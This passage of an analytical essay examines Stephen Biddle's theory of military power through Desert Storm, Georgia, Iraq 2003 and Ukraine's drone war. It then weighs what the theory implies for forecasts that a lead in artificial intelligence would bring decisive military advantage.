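The book's third case is Desert Storm. The 1996 article described a gap in skill and a set of Iraqi mistakes, which the book recasts as a contrast between an army that used the modern system and one that did not. The book also moves the simulations of 73 Easting to a separate chapter and uses the war as one test of a general theory, whereas the article set out to explain the war itself. Desert Storm is an awkward test because the coalition was ahead in both technology and force employment, so most theories would have predicted its victory. Biddle therefore relies on the details of the fighting to distinguish between the explanations.

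The book also gives technology a larger role in explaining who won. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post that praises the book, the Desert Storm chapter calls the outcome overdetermined because the coalition's technology would probably have brought victory regardless of force employment. This is close to Daryl Press's position on victory, but Biddle's explanation of the loss rate stays the same.

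### The statistical tests

Biddle also tested the theory against three datasets. The Correlates of War project records who fought and won wars between states. CDB90, a US Army dataset, describes individual battles, and MILTECH covers the technology of the armies involved. Standard measures of national power, such as population, military spending and the number of soldiers, predicted victory hardly better than a coin toss.

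None of these datasets recorded force employment, so Biddle had to test for it indirectly. He used nationality as a stand-in, assuming that a country's army fights in a similar way from one battle to the next. He also examined how widely results varied. If technology widens the gap between good and bad armies, the spread of battle outcomes should grow over the century, even if the average stays the same. A standard test for unequal variance can check this by comparing early battles with later ones. Biddle found that the results contradicted most of the rival theories' testable predictions and wholly or mostly supported most of the new theory's.

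The battle data are a weak point. The cleaned version of CDB90 has 381 battles from only 18 of the century's 46 interstate wars, and 85 percent of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany. The Vietnam War contributes one battle. The spread of results could also have grown without any new technology if the later battles include more mismatched armies than the earlier ones.

### Can anyone measure force employment?

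A theory that credits victory to good methods can become circular, because it is easy to judge an army's methods by whether it won. This problem has discouraged others from using the idea. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarizes Biddle's survey of earlier work, in which theories of victory rest on numbers, technology or force employment. Those who model combat mathematically tend to leave force employment out or hold it constant, because they believe nobody can measure its effects. Biddle called the record of predictions based on force employment "poor".

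The formal model partly avoids this problem, because an analyst can measure some of its inputs, such as the depth of a defence and the share of troops in reserve, without knowing who won. In *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012), Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the modern system more directly than Biddle's statistics did, using a set of decisive battles. They found that it helped to explain who won. But battles can be identified as decisive only in hindsight, so the choice of cases depends partly on how the wars ended. Grauer and Horowitz also scored each battle as a victory or a defeat, so their study tests explanations of who wins and provides little evidence about loss rates.

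The results of a test on one recent war contradicted the model. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied Biddle's equations to the five-day war of August 2008, in which Russia defeated Georgia. The Russians had more troops, while the Georgians' tanks and aircraft were newer on average. Russian forces advanced about 60 kilometres on the first day of their intervention and about 20 kilometres in a later attack. They broke through, although both speeds were far above the highest at which the model allows a breakthrough. At such speeds, the model predicts a breakthrough only if at least 95 percent of the Georgian forward troops were exposed, and its usual assumption for a poorly prepared defence is 50 percent.

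According to the study, the shock of the attack broke the Georgians' morale and cohesion, which the equations leave out. The theory's failure here is not conclusive, because Georgian exposure was assumed rather than measured, but it shows that the theory can fail a test. Morale and cohesion also matter for Desert Storm. Calculations of exposure do not explain why the Iraqi conscripts surrendered, so Biddle's theory applies best to the Republican Guard.

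### Battles and wars

In June 2005 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable on the book, with essays by Eliot Cohen, Lawrence Freedman, Martin van Creveld, and Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen. Horowitz and Rosen (2005), in *Evolution or Revolution?*, called it "a major contribution to the analysis of military power". They also praised Biddle for examining where power comes from, which political scientists often fail to do although the concept is central to their theories. Freedman, a British historian of strategy, put a harder question in the title of his essay, *A Theory of Battle or a Theory of War?*

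By Biddle's own definitions, the general theory in *Military Power* is a theory of battle. He accepts in the opening chapter that a weak but determined state can defeat a strong one that lacks the will to go on, and that military power is only one cause of a war's outcome. In Operation Michael, for example, the Germans achieved a breakthrough, which almost nobody had managed since 1914, but they lost the war eight months later.

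The distinction also affects how researchers should test the theory. The Correlates of War data count the United States in 1991 and the Soviet Union in its 1939–40 Winter War against Finland both simply as winners, although the Soviet Union suffered more than five casualties for each one it inflicted and the United States suffered fewer than three for every hundred it inflicted.

### Iraq in 2003

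In 2003, an American-led coalition invaded Iraq and fought much the same opponent as in 1991. US forces took Baghdad in three weeks with few losses, and many officials credited speed, precision weapons and better awareness of the battlefield. In *Speed Kills?* (2007), Biddle explained the low losses much as he had explained those of 1991. He argued that they resulted from the combination of the coalition's advanced technology and the Iraqi army's badly prepared positions and poor shooting. He warned that the same small, fast force might do much worse against a more capable enemy.

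The case adds limited independent support because it repeats the 1991 combination of a strong attacker and an inept defender, so it cannot show what a competent Iraqi army would have done. The theory does not cover the years of insurgency that followed.

### Ukraine and drones

Biddle wrote in 2004 that technology could make the modern system obsolete if it reliably found and destroyed targets in any terrain, however well they hid. He did not expect such technology soon. The small drones that both armies have used in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 are the most serious candidate so far.

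In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Biddle argued that the war in Ukraine looked more like the world wars than like a revolution in warfare. Tank losses were heavy, but Germany had lost more tanks in 1943 than it owned at the start of that year. Results still depended on how each side defended. Ukraine broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv in September 2022, but its offensive the following summer stalled against deep, heavily mined positions with reserves behind them. Ukraine's August 2024 attack into Russia's Kursk region fits the same pattern, since its troops crossed a weakly defended border and advanced quickly even though both armies by then had many drones.

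Drones have become much more important since Biddle wrote his essay. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research centre, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's explosive-carrying drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operators' skill.

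These figures show a large change in how armies kill, but drones are not yet the technology that Biddle described. They usually fail to reach their targets, so armies still gain a great deal from hiding, spreading out and jamming the enemy's signals. Drones pose a greater problem for the theory's account of attack. Combined arms and differential concentration both require tanks, guns and infantry to gather near the front, and drones make that dangerous even many kilometres behind it. If even well-trained armies can no longer gather such a force, drones will have changed the results of fighting between skilled opponents, contrary to Biddle's prediction that new technology would have little effect on them.

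The war in Ukraine has not been a clean test of the theory. Both armies expanded quickly with hastily trained troops and have struggled to coordinate large attacks, so Biddle can attribute a failed offensive to poor execution or a deep defence. The strongest evidence against the theory would be a well-trained combined-arms force that attacked a shallow defence and failed because of drones alone.

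## What the argument implies for an AI lead

Some forecasters expect the country that leads in artificial intelligence to gain a military advantage at least as large as the coalition's in 1991. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, using the Gulf War as a central example. Biddle's explanation of the war weakens that example but does not affect some versions of the forecast. Biddle developed his explanation long before modern AI, so applying it to AI is an inference and not his own view.

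### The claim at its strongest

Aschenbrenner uses the war to show "how a 20-30 year lead in military technology can be decisive". Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. Dislodging such a force would normally take three to five times its manpower. Yet the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors, tank sights, fighters and reconnaissance. He thinks AI could also provide a decisive lead without producing "godlike" weapons, since none of these was godlike.

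Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human experts, could do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year's lead in AI would equal at least ten years of weapons development, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the gap he sees in 1991. Robot factories would also produce these better weapons in greater numbers. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and cheap interceptors could stop the rest. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He acknowledges that unknown limits of science and practical frictions could slow all this down.

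The description of Iraq needs some factual corrections. Much of its large army was elsewhere, and the coalition lacked superior numbers only in particular battles. The Republican Guard's blocking force had little time to dig in, because it moved into position only after the ground war began, at most two days before 73 Easting. Its tanks there stood behind heaps of loose sand. The result looks like a triumph of technology partly because the uncorrected description makes the Iraqi defence sound better than it was.

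### Three meanings of "decisive"

People call a military advantage decisive when it wins a war, when it wins with very few losses, or when it lets one side destroy a nuclear rival's ability to strike back. Writers on AI often mean the last of these. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "decisive strategic advantage" in which the leader's capabilities might include cyberattacks that completely disable a rival's means of retaliation. Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the coalition's victory over Iraq with very few losses and ends with the disarming of a nuclear power.

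The war offers only modest evidence about whether a technological lead wins wars. The coalition's technology would probably have beaten that Iraqi army whatever else had happened, as Biddle came to accept, but the coalition was also more skilled and more numerous.

Biddle set out to explain why the coalition won with such low losses, and those low losses are also what make Aschenbrenner's example so striking. If they required Iraqi errors as well as coalition technology, a technological lead alone cannot be expected to produce them.

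The 1991 war is nearly irrelevant to disarming a nuclear rival. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Biddle's general theory excludes nuclear war. Disarming a nuclear rival would also require a far higher rate of success. About half of Iraq's tanks survived the bombing, which the coalition could tolerate because those tanks killed almost nobody. A country that attacked a nuclear rival and missed even a few of its missiles could lose several cities.

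### AI as a better weapon

Suppose AI mainly gives an army sharper sensors, faster targeting and more accurate weapons. On Biddle's account, a skilled army with these advantages would devastate an enemy that leaves its tanks in the open and fails to warn their crews. The Gulf War cannot show how well the same advantages would work against a skilled enemy, because the Coalition did not face one.

In his 1997 reply to Daryl Press, Biddle went further and doubted that the coalition had needed a technological lead. He suspected that if the Iraqis had owned American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own, the results "would have been quite similar". He thought the outcome depended on the gap in skill combined with how advanced the weapons were in absolute terms, while Press thought that only the comparison between the two sides counted. In response, Biddle cited the German assault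 troops of March 1918, who were more skilled than the British and at least as well equipped. They broke through, but their loss rate was at least ten times Israel's in 1967 and at least a hundred times the coalition's in 1991. The same kind of advantage in skill apparently has a larger effect as weapons improve.

If Biddle is right, Aschenbrenner is wrong to attribute the coalition's low losses to a "20-30 year lead". But this part of Biddle's case is only a suspicion. None of his reported simulation runs gave the Iraqis American equipment, and a Republican Guard crew with thermal sights might have seen the American tanks coming through the sandstorm. The safer inference is that badly trained armies would suffer heavy losses against advanced AI weapons, even if both sides had them.

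In a January 2026 study from RAND, an American research organization, Burdette and six colleagues considered whether a skilled army could still hide from AI. The study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, also covers quantity against quality, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The researchers expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, according to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Software could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, and occasionally reveal real forces to deepen the confusion.

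The study calls such software "fog of war machines", a phrase that had already appeared in a 2019 essay in War on the Rocks. The essay suggested that an army could plant signs of fakery in its genuine signals, so that the enemy would have no clean examples for learning to tell real signals from fake ones.

The RAND team also notes that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. This is only limited reassurance for an army trying to hide, because it concerns the worst cases, and computers often find good answers to problems of this kind. The study's simpler and more important point is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Decoys and fake signals would presumably most help armies that already conceal their real vehicles, so AI might widen the gap between good and bad armies,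 much as Biddle thinks earlier technology did.

The study weighs quantity against quality using Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. In this model, a force's strength is the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Three hundred fighters, each nine times as lethal as a cheap drone, have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. A swarm of 950 such drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and wins.

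Germany's Me 262 jet had an advantage of roughly nine to one over the American P-51 in 1945, and the RAND team thinks that is about the most anyone can hope for against a sophisticated peer. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. With equal budgets, the side that bought robots would have 4.7 times as many aircraft, enough under the square law to offset a quality advantage of about 22 to one.

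VII Corps, by contrast, destroyed up to 70 Iraqi armoured vehicles for each one it lost to enemy fire. An exchange rate is not a measure of lethality, but one this extreme suggests that the Iraqis were far from being a peer. The square law also leaves out how the two sides use their forces. Still, if numbers matter as much as the law implies, a lead in algorithms is worth less than a lead in factories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also raises the possibility that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of key weapons such as drones. Aschenbrenner counters that the leader in AI would soon have the factories too.

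### What skill cannot offset

Biddle also makes two concessions that support the AI claim. One is that the standard for a good defence is already very high. Only a nearly error-free defence held up in the simulations of 73 Easting, and Biddle wrote in 1997 that partial improvement gains a defender little against modern weapons. AI could raise the standard further. A sensor network that could pick up one short radio call, a warm engine or fresh tracks in the sand would make small lapses fatal. Every army has such lapses, so at some point no human force might be good enough.

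*Military Power* predicts the opposite, that new weapons will change little between armies that have mastered the modern system. But the battles behind that prediction were all fought in the twentieth century, and Biddle had conceded in 1996 that future weapons might change battle enough to invalidate his conclusions. He put the burden of proof on those who predicted such a change, because revolutions in warfare are uncommon and his article had shown that a major piece of evidence for this one was weaker than people thought. The same reasoning applies to AI. Without the Gulf War as evidence, the forecast has less support, but it could still be true for other reasons.

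Biddle also conceded that skill cannot make up for a very large gap in weapons technology. Press had accused him of making even a hundred years of Iraqi weapons development irrelevant. Biddle replied that it plainly was not, and that an Iraqi army of 2091 would not suffer the fate of the 1991 army if it met an American force with 1991 weapons. "Gross inferiority in either era would surely have been disabling", he wrote. In this example, the American force is the more skilled army, but its weapons are a century older.

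Biddle did not say where gross inferiority begins. The US Marines attacked in tanks designed in the 1960s and lost very few, although they had modern aircraft overhead and faced weak opponents. A gap of 20 or 30 years in one important weapon is therefore not always disabling. Aschenbrenner's analogy describes a gap of two or three decades, where Biddle's objection is strongest. The objection may not apply to the century of progress that Aschenbrenner forecasts, but there was no gap that large in 1991.

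In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that such a gap could open up. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last one was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it bears directly on disarming a nuclear rival, because three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues found that the case that AI will substantially advance science was growing stronger by the day, but that measurements of the effect were still scarce.

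But armies fight with the equipment they have, and turning new knowledge into equipment can take years. Steckler (2026) gives examples in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to get rid of it. THAAD, a missile defence system ordered in 1992, reached the field in 2008, after failed tests that its manufacturer blamed partly on rushed development.

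Those were peacetime programmes. Ukraine, which is fighting for survival, has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Some of the delay is evidently a choice, and a government that believed it had a brief, enormous lead might choose differently. Steckler expects that a total war with an equally strong rival would lower most of the barriers but not all, because factories and component supplies take time to create.

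Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's forces by hacking, which would need no factories. The RAND study gives some reason to doubt this, because AI can also help defenders write software with fewer flaws for attackers to exploit. But an AI system that guards a network is itself a target, and an attacker who took control of it could gain access to everything it protects. Biddle's theory does not apply to hacking, since cover and dispersion do not protect a computer.

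### AI as a source of skill

The discussion so far has treated AI as equipment used by skilled or unskilled soldiers. AI may also do part of the soldiers' job, which would start to make Biddle's distinction between technology and skill less clear.

Staff work is the clearest case. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes AI that combines intelligence reports, refines threat assessments and recommends actions, cutting the time needed for decisions from days to minutes. Steckler reports that, according to an official, image recognition in Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed. American forces relied on Maven in their air campaign against Iran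 in early 2026, but a count of targets struck does not show how many dispersed or hidden forces the system missed, so it cannot test Biddle's argument.

Planning could matter more than speed. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out under realistic conditions. Some situations contain traps, which are moves that look good until several steps later. If a trap becomes visible only at the tenth step, a staff that can plan eight steps ahead will walk into it, and an opponent that can plan twelve ahead can set it. Small improvements in planning may therefore bring no benefit until the horizon is long enough to reveal the trap, and then a large one.

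Coordination in battle is another candidate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Paul Scharre imagined a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Human teams would need an entirely new way to organize, but a swarm of robots could coordinate perfectly and send the right number to each ball.

Present-day software could plausibly have prevented some of Iraq's failures in 1991 by flagging the outposts' silence as a warning, setting the tank guns to the right range and adjusting artillery fire onto moving targets. It could also have told engineers how to dig a proper tank position, though someone would still have had to dig it. Robotic crews would not have run for shelter when shells exploded. Much of what Biddle calls skill takes armies years to learn, but in future they might be able to buy some of it.

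That could favour either side. If only the leader has such systems, it gains better weapons and better skill together, the combination that Biddle says produced the low losses of 1991. His mechanism would then support Aschenbrenner's prediction. Computing power would also become a military resource. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that strategic advantage may come to depend less on scarce, highly trained people and more on plentiful computing. That passage is about research, but if software also supplied skill in battle, a large lead in computing could become a lead in skill.

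If weaker armies acquire the same AI systems, they will make fewer of the mistakes that advanced weapons exploit, and the leading country's weapons will achieve less. Authoritarian governments that distrust independent junior officers might gain the most. Aschenbrenner warns that one leader could control an entirely obedient robotic army. Such an army might disperse and manoeuvre in small units without the government having to trust junior officers. According to the RAND study, AI will probably not end the need for local decisions, because units at the front will still know things that headquarters does not. But a machine could make some of those decisions.

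AI also introduces new errors. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) warns that large language models fail in unfamiliar ways and can be hacked and manipulated. An opponent who learned to trigger such failures could exploit them, as the coalition exploited the Iraqi practice of heaping sand around vehicles. If every unit ran the same model, they might all make the same mistake at once.

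On the battlefield, people still supply most of the skill. Steckler cites an analyst's estimate that at least 80 percent of a drone mission's success in Ukraine depends on the pilot. New pilots need about three months to become minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. Small drones cannot carry much computing power, and the best image-recognition models that run on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions.

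### How long a lead would last

In the 1990s the United States had stealth and precision weapons that almost nobody else could make. Scharre argued in June 2026 that drones and AI will not give it a comparable advantage, because both are spreading quickly to smaller states and armed groups. Elbaum describes one way this happens in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026). The Pentagon's tools draw on AI models that companies have released to the public, so a rival can copy much of their ability by training its own models on their answers, without breaking into any military system.

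The difficulty of using AI well would slow the leader down too. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told the OpenAI team that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the forces absorb it, and compared an unprepared force to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Steckler lists eight kinds of barrier, from technical limits to habits of command. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The US Army took twelve years just to replace its fitness test. A rival with slightly worse AI and a more adaptable army could plausibly get more out of the technology than the leader does.

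The value of a short lead also depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or suddenly. *Against racing to AGI* points out that very advanced AI might dominate an opponent that has only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over one that is slightly behind. Pruet and colleagues contrast gradual improvement with sudden jumps in capability. If improvement is gradual, the country that is behind loses little by waiting. If it expects a jump that will leave it defenceless, it has a reason to sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme first. The larger the advantage a rival expects the leader to gain, the less likely the leader is to have the years free from interference that it would need to turn that advantage into weapons.
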